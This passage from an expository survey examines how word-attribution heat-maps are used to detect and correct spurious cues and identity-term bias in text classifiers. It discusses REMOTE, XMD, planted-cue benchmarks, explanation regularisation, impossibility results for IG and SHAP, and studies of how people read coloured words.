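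The formula has two awkward consequences. First, SOC replaces the neighbouring words before it measures anything. If it replaces "vermin" with something neutral, "Muslims" scores 2 whether or not "vermin" is masked, and the interaction comes out as zero. The measure therefore works only if the sampling leaves the second phrase in place. Second, an annotator may ask for "Muslims" to score 0 and for its interaction with "vermin" to score 1 in the same sentence. By the formula, "Muslims" would then have to score −1 once "vermin" is masked, as if it were a sign of harmlessness. This conflict was probably rare, since 291 of the 370 posts that soft matching found for the HatEval classifier had a target for only one phrase or one pair.

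Advice about interactions did little by itself. For the HatEval classifier, penalising attribution scores alone raised F1 on Gab from 29.5 to 36.8, penalising interactions alone raised it to 31.8, and penalising both raised it to 39.9. The first and last of these figures varied by more than four points between runs, so the extra benefit of penalising interactions is uncertain.

### How long it took and what it yielded

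An annotator took 12 seconds to label a hate-speech post, 5 seconds to inspect its heat-map and 25 seconds to write an explanation. For a film review, the times were 4, 2 and 14 seconds.

| | HatEval to Gab | Stormfront to Gab | Music to film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total annotation time | 80 minutes | 94 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Items labelled | 212 | 285 | 47 |
| Explanations written | 34 (16%) | 40 (14%) | 29 (62%) |
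| Time per explanation, including items without one | 141 seconds | 141 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Strict matches, and share labelled correctly | 329 (75.1%) | 237 (71.7%) | 1,308 (94.2%) |
| Soft matches, and share labelled correctly | 370 (69.2%) | 278 (65.8%) | 1,737 (91.7%) |

Inspecting a map is cheap. Most of the cost of a hate-speech explanation came from reading and labelling posts that yielded none.

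Under strict matching, three quarters of the posts that the rules marked as hateful were hateful, compared with only about one in eleven Gab posts overall. The annotators also checked one another's explanations and agreed fully more than 90% of the time. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each checker only had to accept or reject a finished explanation. Two people who started from the same blank map might have picked different words.

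The 47 film-review sentences yielded 29 explanations (62%). The classifier's F1 on these sentences was 83.5, so it probably got only about eight of them wrong. Most of the explanations must therefore concern sentences it labelled correctly. Perhaps the classifier often reached the right answer for bad reasons, or perhaps the annotators often disliked colours that had little to do with how it worked. Yao and colleagues define a fault as a score that does not align with human judgement, so a complaint counts as a fault in both cases.

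For hate speech, the researchers kept only explanations of posts that the annotator had labelled hateful, because hate speech was less common in the Gab posts than in the source collections. This is a serious restriction for studying over-emphasised identity terms, since these terms typically do harm by causing false alarms on harmless posts. When the researchers tried explanations of harmless posts alone on the HatEval classifier, F1 rose only to 32.1 and the measured bias got worse. It is unclear why the bias increased.

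This restriction also makes the yields hard to interpret. A random sample of 212 Gab posts should contain about 19 hateful ones, yet the annotators wrote 34 explanations. They may have written several for some posts, or counted more posts as hateful than the original labels did, so the 16% is not a reliable estimate of the share of maps with a visible fault.

### Labels did most of the work

An explanation in REMOTE supplies two things, a label for every matched sentence and advice about particular words. Only the advice depends directly on reading the map. The next table separates their effects for the standard version of BERT, tested on Gab. The gap is the false-positive gap from the FIND experiments, now added up over a whole list of identity terms in 77,000 artificial sentences, so it can exceed 100. (One table in the paper appears to have the two hate-speech headings swapped. The figures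 here follow the tables that agree with each other.)

| Retraining with | HatEval classifier: F1 | Gap | Stormfront classifier: F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.5 ± 2.5 | 115.6 | 42.1 ± 1.5 | 16.0 |
| SOC advice alone | 39.9 ± 4.4 | 56.2 | 45.7 ± 1.4 | 12.6 |
| Rule-generated labels alone | 45.1 ± 2.2 | 80.2 | 49.0 ± 0.5 | 59.2 |
| The same labels, keeping the weights near their old values | 46.3 ± 0.2 | 77.1 | 49.9 ± 0.8 | 86.4 |
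| The same labels, keeping the predictions near the old ones | 46.3 ± 0.9 | 65.4 | 49.4 ± 1.1 | 49.7 |
| Labels and SOC advice | 46.6 ± 1.1 | 49.0 | 51.1 ± 1.6 | 34.6 |
| Labels and integrated-gradients advice | 47.2 ± 1.3 | 129.5 | 49.5 ± 1.1 | 12.8 |
| All the original Gab labels | 51.5 ± 0.9 | 333.3 | 52.9 ± 1.0 | 115.0 |

The HatEval classifier's F1 rose by 17.1 points, of which 15.6 came from the labels and 1.5 from adding SOC advice. That 1.5 is about the size of the standard error with three runs. Two standard techniques that use no advice, and only stop the retrained model from drifting too far, came within 0.3 points of the full method. Results for film reviews were similar. Labels raised F1 from 83.5 to 86.0 and adding advice raised it to 87.3, but keeping the weights near their old values gave 86.8 without advice.

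The advice seems to matter more for bias. It reduced the HatEval classifier's gap from 80.2 to 49.0. For the Stormfront classifier, the labels alone raised the gap from 16.0 to 59.2, and the advice brought it back down to 34.6, still more than double its original value. With integrated gradients instead of SOC, the Stormfront classifier's gap fell to 12.8, but the HatEval classifier's rose above its starting point.

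Results for other networks are no steadier. The full method cut the gap for the larger version of BERT on both moves, from 124.3 to 15.3 and from 17.1 to 10.0, but increased it for RoBERTa on both, from 61.6 to 97.8 and from 43.8 to 77.5. A small gap can also be misleading, because a classifier that never flags anything has a gap of zero. In the last row of the table, training on all the original Gab labels gave the HatEval classifier the best F1 and the worst gap, so a classifier can get better at its task while treating identity terms less evenly.

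The HatEval classifier gained ten points in the rows for advice alone, but this isn't a clean test of the annotators' judgement because some advice also acts as a label. If REMOTE raises the score of "vermin" for the label "hate", it also raises the probability that the whole post is hateful. Since all these posts came from rules for hateful ones, the advice could have taught the classifier to flag more posts of this kind even if the annotators had chosen their words carelessly.

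### The missing comparison with unexplained posts

Yao and colleagues compared REMOTE with ordinary labelling that took the same time. In the 80 minutes spent on the HatEval classifier, an annotator could have labelled 394 random Gab posts. Fine-tuning on those gave an F1 of 41.0, compared with 46.6 for REMOTE.

The two training sets differ in more than their use of maps. A random sample of 394 posts would include about 36 hateful ones, while the rules correctly identified about 247. REMOTE also added 1,400 random posts that it assumed were harmless, though about 130 of them probably weren't. Having many more hateful examples could explain much of the advantage. Someone writing rules for recognising hate speech without looking at any map might also have found many hateful posts, but nobody tried this.

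No one knew which words the classifiers depended on, either. Annotators gave no explanation for at least 178 of the 212 posts in the HatEval experiment. Some of the maps for those posts may have shown nothing wrong, and on others the annotators may have overlooked a cue or accepted one that looked reasonable. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, so it does not show how often annotators missed a cue. A rare cue might also not have appeared in the 212 posts.

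### XMD, a program for the same loop

Annotators need some training to write conditions about X, Y and Z. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the process with a web page where users click on words. The program draws a map with a gradient-based method, takes the user's corrections and retrains the model with a penalty.

XMD has two views. One shows a single text, and clicking a coloured word shows buttons to add importance, remove it or undo the choice. The other ranks words by their average score across the training texts that contain them. Clicking "muslims" in that list shows every text with the word, and removing it sets its target score to zero in all of them. The paper's example includes a harmless sentence, "There is a big difference between muslims and terrorists", which a BERT classifier labelled hateful.

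The single-text view includes only texts that the classifier labelled correctly. Lee and colleagues explain that the map shows evidence for the predicted label, while the user gives feedback about the true one, so mixing the two would train the model incorrectly. But this means users can find the false alarm about Muslims and terrorists only through the ranked list. Removing a word through the list removes it everywhere, including in posts where it names the people under attack. REMOTE's rules can distinguish those posts from others, but they require more work per complaint.

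In the efficiency test, two graduate students annotated 50 texts each way. They took about 60 seconds per text with XMD, compared with about 110 when they had to mark the important words without a map. For the accuracy tests, Lee and colleagues used existing data instead of people reading maps. They treated existing human highlights as a user's clicks for sentiment, and used a ready-made list of identity terms for hate speech.

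With feedback from those simulated users, the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on film-review sentences rose from 93.4% to 94.0% on similar sentences, from 89.1% to 92.3% on Amazon reviews, from 89.0% to 94.4% on Yelp reviews and from 82.0% to 94.0% on full-length film reviews. The hate-speech results were mixed. Lee and colleagues tried six versions of the penalty on a classifier trained on Stormfront, and four of them lowered its accuracy on Gab posts. As in the earlier studies with simulated readers, the feedback was designed to be correct.

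### Would random words have done as well?

In both REMOTE and the sentiment half of XMD, people said which words should matter, the developers retrained the model accordingly, and the model improved. This could suggest that the people were right about the words. One way to test that inference is to repeat the training with words chosen at random.

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this with human rationales, the words that annotators highlight as the reason for a label. The experiment follows the same logic as REMOTE but isn't a direct repeat, because the annotators had not looked at a model's map and the penalty applied to attention weights rather than attribution scores. For each training text, the team randomly picked as many words as the annotators had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible. They trained BERT and a related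 network, DeBERTa, on sentiment, hate speech and stance (whether a text supports or opposes something). They also tried a penalty that spread attention evenly over all the words.

Random words often worked about as well as words highlighted by people. Trained on 500 film reviews without an attention penalty, BERT had an F1 of 0.74. Penalising mismatch between its attention and the chosen words raised F1 to 0.89 with human highlights and 0.87 with random words, averaged over five ways of measuring the mismatch. A penalty that encouraged even attention gave 0.73, so adding just any attention penalty wasn't enough.

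The team suspected that the penalty works like noise, making it harder for a model to memorise its training data. To check, they shuffled the labels so that a model could learn them only by memorising. The ordinary models soon began to do so, but the penalised ones did not, and their training curves looked much alike whether the words were chosen by people or at random.

In their final experiment, which used a planted cue, the choice of words did matter. They changed the sentence-ending punctuation in some of the 500 training reviews to exclamation marks if the review was positive and question marks if it was negative. The random selection never included these marks, so neither group of penalised models learned to attend to them directly. When 75% of the training reviews contained the cue, BERT without a penalty had an F1 of 0.55 on unmodified reviews. With a penalty, the F1, again averaged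 over the five measures, rose to 0.77 using human highlights but only to 0.60 using random words.

That is good evidence that human judgement can add something when a strong cue is present, but the penalty did not stop BERT from relying on the cue. On reviews with the punctuation reversed, so that question marks went with praise, BERT's F1 stayed at almost exactly zero with every version of the penalty. When only 25% of the training reviews carried the cue, the best F1 on reversed reviews with human highlights was 0.27, compared with 0.07 without a penalty.

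Herrewijnen and colleagues measured the probability that a highlighted word had a higher score than another word in the same text, where 0.5 is chance. With one version of the penalty and the cue in 75% of reviews, BERT's F1 on unmodified reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The probability rose from 0.49 to 0.69 for attention, but only from 0.54 to 0.55 for SHAP. Either the model had changed in a way that the highlights do not capture, or SHAP failed to detect the change. A developer who judged the retraining by SHAP maps would have seen almost no difference.

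### A model can satisfy the penalty and keep its habits

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, had already found something similar for sentiment. They penalised the attention in a network's top layer, then applied the same kind of measure to the results of several attribution methods. The score for top-layer attention rose from 0.36 to 0.79. It stayed at 0.51 for gradient times input and at 0.58 for a method that traces contributions through every layer, and rose from 0.59 to 0.65 for one other method. They conclude that the network mostly rearranged its last layer and did the same computation as before in the lower layers.

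They could force a deeper change by penalising a measure that covers all the layers and requiring a close match. Other methods then also gave the highlighted words higher scores. But F1 fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on film-review sentences like those used in training, and it also fell on all four collections from elsewhere. The classifiers that actually relied more on the highlighted words performed worse, so that reliance can hardly explain why the milder penalty had helped.

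XMD's largest gain, 12 points on the full-length film reviews, may owe a lot to an unlucky baseline run. XMD's unpenalised model had an accuracy of 82.0% on those reviews. Ferreira and colleagues trained a very similar network on the same sentences 15 times without a penalty, and its F1 on the reviews averaged 91.0, with a standard deviation of 4.4. They note that the penalty's average benefit comes partly from having fewer bad runs.

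The inference fails in the other direction too, because good highlights do not guarantee a better model. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, measured how much of a prediction survives when a model reads only the highlighted words:

sufficiency = f(whole text) − f(highlighted words alone)

Here f is the probability of a given label, and a score near zero means that the highlighted words are enough for the prediction. They computed this score for four kinds of transformer on six datasets and compared it with the benefit of training on the highlights. Highlights that were enough for a prediction did not reliably lead to better classifiers. Training on highlights could help on texts from a new subject area, but the results varied by task and model.

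REMOTE is less exposed to some of these problems. SOC and integrated gradients measure a word's effect on the whole network's output, so a model cannot satisfy the penalty just by rearranging its top layer. REMOTE's annotators also commented on particular faults instead of highlighting everything relevant. But Yao and colleagues did not include a control with random words. A fair control would keep the same matched sentences and labels but attach each piece of advice to a randomly chosen word. If the HatEval classifier's gap still fell from 80.2 to about 49, the annotators' choice of words would not explain the drop.

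## Planted cues: which methods put the guilty token on top

Nobody could count the cues that REMOTE's annotators missed, because the words its classifiers depended on were unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. They insert a meaningless token into some training texts, make it determine the label, and check whether an attribution method gives that token the highest score. Bastings and colleagues tested four families of methods this way and found that seemingly minor settings could change the results from near-perfect to very poor.

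### Planting a cue and checking that the model uses it

Their procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a type of cue, such as a single token that decides the label.
2. Copy texts at random from a real collection, insert the cue at random positions, and give each copy the label that the cue dictates, whatever the text says. Adding these copies makes the training set 20% larger.
3. Train one model on the mixture and another of the same design on the original texts alone.
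4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the cue.
5. Rank the tokens in these new texts with each attribution method and see how high the cue comes.

The fourth step establishes that the cue is the right answer. The models trained on the mixture labelled more than 99.9% of the new texts correctly on average, while the clean models labelled 50% correctly, so only the cue could have revealed the label. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy on ordinary test texts by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so a developer who looked only at that score would not have noticed the problem.

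Bastings and colleagues planted three types of cue, using invented tokens such as "#0" and "#1" that the original texts never contained.

- Single token: a text with "#0" has label 0, and a text with "#1" has label 1.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

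The two-token cues are modelled on phrases like "3 out of 10" in a film review, where the "3" alone doesn't show whether the review is positive. For these cues, the researchers also scattered some of the special tokens through ordinary training texts without changing the labels, so the model had to learn the combination.

They used single sentences from film reviews (20 tokens on average), full-length film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which were toxic. They trained BERT and a bidirectional LSTM (the older type of network from the FIND experiments) on each dataset.

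### Two ways to score a ranking

If the cue has k tokens, precision at k is the share of the k highest-ranked tokens that belong to the cue:

precision at k = (cue tokens among the top k) / k

Mean rank is how far down the list one has to go, on average, to find every token of the cue.

Suppose a review contains the cue tokens "#0" and "#1", and a method ranks "#0" first, "dull" second and "#1" seventh. Precision is 0.5 because the top two include one of the two cue tokens, and the rank is 7 because the lower-ranked cue token is seventh. A perfect ranking would have a precision of 1 and a rank of 2.

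Two methods can have similar precision but very different ranks. With the ordered pair in Wikipedia comments, the LSTM's gradients had a precision of 0.56 and a mean rank of 13 with the L2 norm, compared with 0.60 and 21 with averaging. Averaging had slightly higher precision, but a reader would have to go much further down the list to find the whole cue.

### The same gradient, good and useless

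The table gives precision for sentences, full reviews and Wikipedia comments, in that order. IG explains the logit here, and LIME replaces the words it removes with the unknown-word token.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient, L2 norm | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.99 | 1.00, 0.96, 1.00 |
| BERT, gradient of the logit, averaged | 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.44, 0.38, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.41, 0.44 |
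| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, IG from zeros | 0.29, 0.59, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.50, 0.47 |
| BERT, IG from padding | 0.79, 0.28, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.47, 0.46 | 0.14, 0.27, 0.18 |
| BERT, IG from mask tokens | 0.71, 0.99, 0.69 | 0.58, 0.62, 0.50 | 0.71, 0.61, 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME, 100 copies | 0.89, 0.91, 0.67 | 0.80, 0.62, 0.54 | 0.71, 0.44, 0.51 |
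| BERT, LIME, 1,000 copies | 0.97, 0.99, 0.98 | 0.87, 0.75, 0.58 | 0.77, 0.70, 0.75 |
| BERT, LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.88, 0.77, 0.59 | 0.77, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient, L2 norm | 0.95, 1.00, 0.37 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.51, 0.52, 0.56 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.76, 0.35, 0.68 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.88 |

For BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings, and its lowest score was 0.87. Averaging the same gradients gave scores between 0.34 and 0.46, whether the method explained the probability or the logit. A software library could easily offer either the norm or the average under the name "gradient".

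On the LSTM, the L2 norm fell to about 0.5 for every two-token cue. It usually ranked one of the two tokens near the top and the other far below. For the ordered pair in full reviews, a reader would have to go through 50 tokens on average to find both. Gradient times input, which did badly on BERT, found every single-token cue in the LSTM but only about a third of the token-in-context cue in full reviews. Testing it on the LSTM with only the single-token cue would not have revealed this weakness. Bastings and colleagues suspect that the gradient works better on BERT because the model's residual connections, which carry each layer's input past that layer, make the gradients less noisy.

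On BERT, IG with a baseline of zeros scored exactly the same as gradient times input, so the extra computation brought no improvement. Mask tokens made a better baseline in most settings, but IG still never beat the L2 norm.

These figures come from one trained copy of each model and one run, so a difference of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. But the gap between the L2 norm and the average appears with every cue and every collection.

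### How a minus sign can bury a cue

With 3,000 copies, LIME's precision for the token-in-context cue in full reviews was 0.77, but its mean rank was 97. A precision of 0.77 means that both tokens were in the top two in at least half of the reviews. For the mean rank to reach 97, the token LIME missed in the other reviews must have ranked around 200th or lower, close to the bottom of a typical review.

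The most likely reason is the sign of the score. Bastings and colleagues ranked tokens from the strongest support for the prediction to the strongest evidence against it, so a cue token with a large negative score goes to the end. The L2 norm avoids this because it can't be negative. In a heat-map, though, a strongly negative token would be deep red, and a reader might well notice it. So the test may underestimate how useful signed methods are to someone looking at colours, although the reader would still get the direction of the token's effect wrong.

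The same point makes the "eastwood" sentence less puzzling. The L2 norm ranked that name highest, gradient times input and LIME ranked it lowest, and IG ranked it in between. If "lowest" means most negative, every method except IG attributed a large effect to the name, and gradient times input and LIME scored it as evidence against the predicted label. The planted-cue results give a developer some reason to trust the L2 norm here, because the model was BERT, but nobody planted "eastwood", so the right answer for that sentence is unknown.

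*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) also found the direction of an effect harder to recover than its size. It compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effect of changing each feature directly. The scores correlated with the size of the effect (0.26 in one version of the test and 0.28 in the other) but not significantly with its direction. These features are patterns in the model's internal numbers, not words in the text, so the result is only indirect evidence about heat-maps.

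### What a precision of 0.99 leaves out

High precision means the method ranks a known token first. Bastings and colleagues did not test whether people could identify the problem by looking at the maps. A person would probably notice "#0" in a film review immediately, because it looks like a typing error. A director's surname would be easier to overlook, and a rule about which of two tokens comes first would be hard to guess, however many coloured reviews the person read.

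Precision also doesn't measure false alarms. Even if a classifier has no spurious cue, some token in every text will be coloured most strongly. The planted cue was as strong as possible, since it fully determined the label in every synthetic text.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects to both gradient and perturbation methods on theoretical grounds. It sets two conditions for faithful scores: they should predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed inputs should resemble the model's training data. It argues that gradients fail the first condition because they measure the effect of tiny changes, while people think of removing a word. It also argues that perturbation methods fail the second. The L2 norm's success with BERT shows that a method can fail a strict definition and still rank a decisive cue first. But to judge whether a token is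 over-emphasised, a reader needs to know roughly how much it contributed, not only where it ranks.

### Why an earlier test found only one cue in eight

At about the same time, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) looked for spurious cues in BERT classifiers in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Bastings and colleagues report that Pezeshkpour's team found single-token cues in film-review sentences only 12% to 13% of the time. Taken alone, that result would suggest that heat-maps are nearly useless for finding such cues.

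Bastings and colleagues attribute the earlier result to the settings, because the earlier team averaged each token's gradient. Averaging explains much of the difference, since the L2 norm scored 0.99 on the same kind of cue. It can't explain all of it, because averaged gradients still scored 0.41 in Bastings and colleagues' own test, about three times the earlier result. The earlier team also averaged IG scores, but if they averaged finished scores, this shouldn't affect the ranking, because it divides every token's total by the same number. IG's baseline is a more likely explanation for the IG result.

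### Looking for the cue in the training texts

A heat-map can colour only words in the text being classified, but a model learns spurious cues from its training texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore combined token scores with instance attribution, which finds the training texts that most influenced a given prediction. They call the combination training-feature attribution.

If I(t, s) is the influence of training text s on the prediction for test text t, one version scores the tokens of s by the gradient

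∂I(t, s) / ∂x_i

where x_i is the embedding of token i in the training text. A high score means that this token is largely responsible for the training text's influence. In their illustration, a classifier wrongly labels "yo! that's sick" toxic. The method retrieves the training text "shut up!" and highlights the exclamation mark, which suggests that the model has learned to associate the punctuation with abuse.

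They estimated a training text's influence either by how the prediction would change if that text had more weight, or by how similar the model's representations of the training text and the classified text were. To save a developer from reading dozens of maps, they also counted which tokens ranked highest across the most and least influential training texts. In another version, they trained a word-weight classifier to tell these two groups of texts apart and listed the words with the largest weights.

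They tried this on ratings such as "8/10", a cue that occurs naturally in film reviews. BERT relied on these ratings: inverting them in 100 test reviews changed 34% of its predictions. IG put a number from 1 to 10 among its five highest-scoring tokens in 78% of the reviews, and plain gradients did so in 64%. The best two combinations did so in 99% and 98%. But the six combinations they tried ranged from 48% to 99%, so a user who picked one without testing could easily do worse than with ordinary IG.

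The combination has a clearer advantage when the cue isn't a particular word. Some models that judge whether one sentence follows from another answer "yes" whenever the two share most of their words, so they might wrongly conclude from "The banker is in a tall building" that the banker is tall. In the test set, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so colouring the shared words reveals nothing. In influential training texts, where only some words are shared, the highest-scoring token was a shared one in 38% to 81% of cases, depending on the version, compared with 17% expected by chance.

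In a collection of tweets, the method listed "white", "trash", "!" and "you" among the most important tokens in wrongly labelled tweets. Masking "white" changed 33% of the predictions for tweets that contained it, and masking an exclamation mark changed 8%, compared with 2% for a random token. The experiment treated "white" as a spurious cue, which is debatable because "white trash" is an insult and both words were on the list.

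### Nine students search for planted words

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also asked people to find planted cues. They trained BERT on film reviews in which certain neutral adjectives, common first names or pronouns indicated the label. Nine graduate students with experience of similar models did three tasks, each with a different method and a different type of cue. For each task, they saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could enter their own texts to see how it responded. They knew they were looking for words that were associated with one label in the training data.

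| What the students saw | Cues correctly identified | Texts they tried on the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews, without colours | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| IG heat-maps of the misclassified reviews | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training reviews with coloured tokens | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

Uncoloured training reviews were almost useless, and most students who had only those gave up early. The advantage of the combined method over IG is less certain, because each method had only nine sessions. Students also tried more texts on the model when they used the combined method, so some of the extra success may have come from their own experiments. The study had no group that could try texts on the model without seeing an explanation.

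Even with the best method, students missed more than half of the cues, although they had been told what kind of thing to look for and saw only reviews the model had misclassified. The results do not show why. IG may have left the planted words pale, or the students may have seen them in a strong colour and not found them suspicious.

### Actor names in a prompted language model

BERT and the LSTM are old designs, and many developers now classify texts by prompting a general language model. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) came closer to this in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*. They prompted GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to choose between "A: negative" and "B: positive" for a film review, and trained it on 24,862 reviews. They also used a more realistic cue than "#0", putting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones.

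The model learned the cue from very few reviews. With the names in 0.3% of the training set, it correctly labelled 84% of positive reviews with their original names but only 54% when the "negative" actor replaced them. For negative reviews, accuracy fell from 70% to 33% with the "positive" actor. At 1%, the model misclassified every review whose actor was associated with the wrong label. Even an inconsistent cue had an effect. When each name was in 0.1% of the reviews and a fifth of those had the opposite label, accuracy fell by four points.

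Eshuijs and colleagues also dealt with the false-alarm problem that a ranking ignores. They took 1,000 positive reviews and scored the name in each one twice, once with the planted actor and once with a random name of the same gender. A useful method should give clearly higher scores to the planted name. They measured this by the chance that a planted name outscores a random one, and by the distance between the two average scores relative to their spread:

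d = (average for planted names − average for random names) / standard deviation

They ignored the sign of the scores, so a name with a large negative score could still rank high. LIME separated the names better than IG did at every frequency they tried.

A new method of theirs, head-based token attribution, was about as good as LIME on the first measure and better on the second. It uses the attention heads. In GPT-2, a few heads in the later layers attended strongly to the planted names and pushed the output towards a label before the model had read the rest of the review. The method selects heads with a strong effect on the label and gives each token the score

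Σ (attention the head pays to the token) × (push towards a label that the head takes from it)

The method needs one run of the model, while their version of LIME needed 3,000. Misleading names lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, and switching off the selected heads cut that loss to 6 points, with almost no effect on reviews that kept their original names. However, they warn that when a model processes a sentence correctly, it may gather the meaning at the final full stop. The method would then give a high score to a punctuation mark that has no importance of its own.

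They didn't include the L2 norm of the gradient, so their experiment does not show whether the best method for BERT also works on GPT-2. A method that works on GPT-2 also may not work on larger models. In the comparison by Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, even the best methods were much worse at revealing biased predictions from Qwen3-4B than from BERT.

### Does the method work backwards from the answer?

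In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that an attribution method justifies the output after the fact. It might give high scores to words that merely accompany the label, rather than tracing how the words in the text led to it. They call this explanatory inversion.

They test for it by adding a word after training. In their text experiment, they trained TinyBERT, a two-layer version of BERT, to label a sentence positive if it contained "apple" or "banana". They then inserted "peach" into 95% of the positive test sentences. The model could not have learned this cue, so they counted any importance a method gave to "peach" as the method's mistake.

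Their inversion score combines two quantities:

IS = √[ (R² + (1 − F)²) / 2 ]

R is the correlation between changes in a token's attribution score and changes in the model's output when that token is altered. F is the average effect of removing a token, weighted by the attribution scores. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst. Inserting "peach" raised the score from 0.61 to 0.71 for SHAP and from 0.62 to 0.68 for IG, but only from 0.58 to 0.59 for LIME.

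These numbers are weak evidence of inversion in text. A sentence with neither "apple" nor "banana" has no word whose removal would change the label, so F is close to zero for that sentence even if the map is perfect. F is also close to zero when a sentence contains both words, because either one is enough for the label. The high scores before anyone added "peach" may therefore come more from the formula than from the methods.

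A high correlation R isn't obviously bad, because if changing a word changes the output, a faithful score for that word should often change too. Tan and colleagues state at one point that a higher R means less inversion, but in their formula it means more.

The choice of "peach" is also unfortunate because TinyBERT was pretrained on general text and probably represents the word much like the other two fruits. "Peach" may therefore have actually affected the model's output, in which case a method that coloured it was right. LIME and IG also explain one sentence at a time, so they cannot take into account that "peach" usually appears with positive labels elsewhere in the test set.

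As a remedy, Tan and colleagues alter each feature slightly, in ways that leave the prediction the same, and record how far its attribution score moves on average. They then shrink unstable scores:

new score = old score / (1 + λ × average movement)

With λ at 1, the correction turns a score of 2 that moves by 1 on average into a score of 1. On a scale of 0 to 100, it reduced the rise caused by "peach" from 10.0 points to 2.2 for SHAP, but increased it from 0.4 to 2.1 for LIME. Across all the tables, images and texts, it reduced the rise by an average of only 1.8 points.

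### What IG and SHAP cannot guarantee

The tests so far show how methods perform on particular models. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that, for some methods, a user may be unable to safely conclude anything from the scores alone.

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as IG and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, when one model is the sum of two others, each word's score is the sum of its scores in those two. The models must also come from a family flexible enough to change their behaviour near a given input without changing their output at that input or at the baseline. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

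Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether the output would respond in a particular way to a change in a feature. The rule's sensitivity is how often it answers "yes" when that is correct, and its specificity is how often it answers "no" when that is correct. Someone who ignores the map and answers "yes" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat that total in the worst case.

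Two classifiers with different faults can give the same token the same attribution score. In an invented example, one classifier adds 2 to the logit for any director's name, while the other adds 2 for "Spielberg" and nothing for a director absent from its training data. Both add nothing for the padding token that serves as the baseline. IG and Shapley values give "Spielberg" a score of 2 in both classifiers, because completeness ties the score to the difference in logit between the name and the padding. But replacing "Spielberg" with the name of an unknown director leaves the first classifier's logit unchanged and lowers the second's by 2. The map therefore cannot show whether the fault concerns Spielberg or directors' names in general.

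The same argument applies to white words. A score of zero for "Spielberg" is correct if the classifier ignores directors altogether, but also if it treats "Spielberg" like padding and subtracts 2 for "Seagal". A white "Spielberg" therefore doesn't rule out that the classifier relies on names.

This result describes the worst case, so IG and SHAP may still usually beat guessing on the classifiers people actually train. It is also consistent with the planted-cue experiments, where IG sometimes found the cue almost every time. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, so how often the problem arises in text is an open question. The proof also doesn't cover plain gradients, which are not complete. A gradient shows how the output responds to very small changes in the input, but swapping one name for another is a large change.

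Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. A developer who suspects that the classifier over-emphasises "Spielberg" can put twenty other directors' names into the same review and look at the outputs, which takes far fewer runs than a typical LIME map. But the developer has to suspect the name first, and may need a heat-map to find it.

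## How people misread coloured words and disagree over which should count

Even if every attribution score is correct, a person still has to interpret the colours and judge which words should be highlighted. In experiments, people rated words of the same colour differently depending on the words' length or the colour of neighbouring words. People who agree on a text's label also often disagree about which words justify it.

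### Rating a word from its colour

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, studied how people read colours that carry no information about the model. They showed 50 Mechanical Turk workers 150 short sentences from English online reviews, presented as the input to a sentiment classifier. For each worker, they gave every word a random shade of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important), which produced 7,500 ratings.

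In a real heat-map, emotional words may have higher scores because the classifier relies on them, so a reader who rates them highly could be correct. When the shades are random, any link between a word's meaning or length and its rating must come from the reader.

The team separated these influences with a generalised additive mixed model. It treats each rating as a position on a continuous scale, which estimated cut-off points divide into seven steps:

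position = f₁(colour) + f₂(word length) + f₃(place in the session) + … + the participant's own tendency

Each f is a curve that the data can bend, so an effect can rise and then fall. The last term allows for people who rate everything high. (The full model also covers pairs of properties and differences between sentences.)

Colour had by far the largest effect, so participants mostly read the map as intended. But several other properties changed the ratings of equally coloured words. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues think they rose because longer words have larger coloured boxes. Ratings also rose gradually as participants worked through the 150 sentences. They were lower in longer sentences and when other words in the sentence were darker. Strongly positive and negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones. Schuff and colleagues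 plot the shape of each effect but don't convert the effects into rating points.

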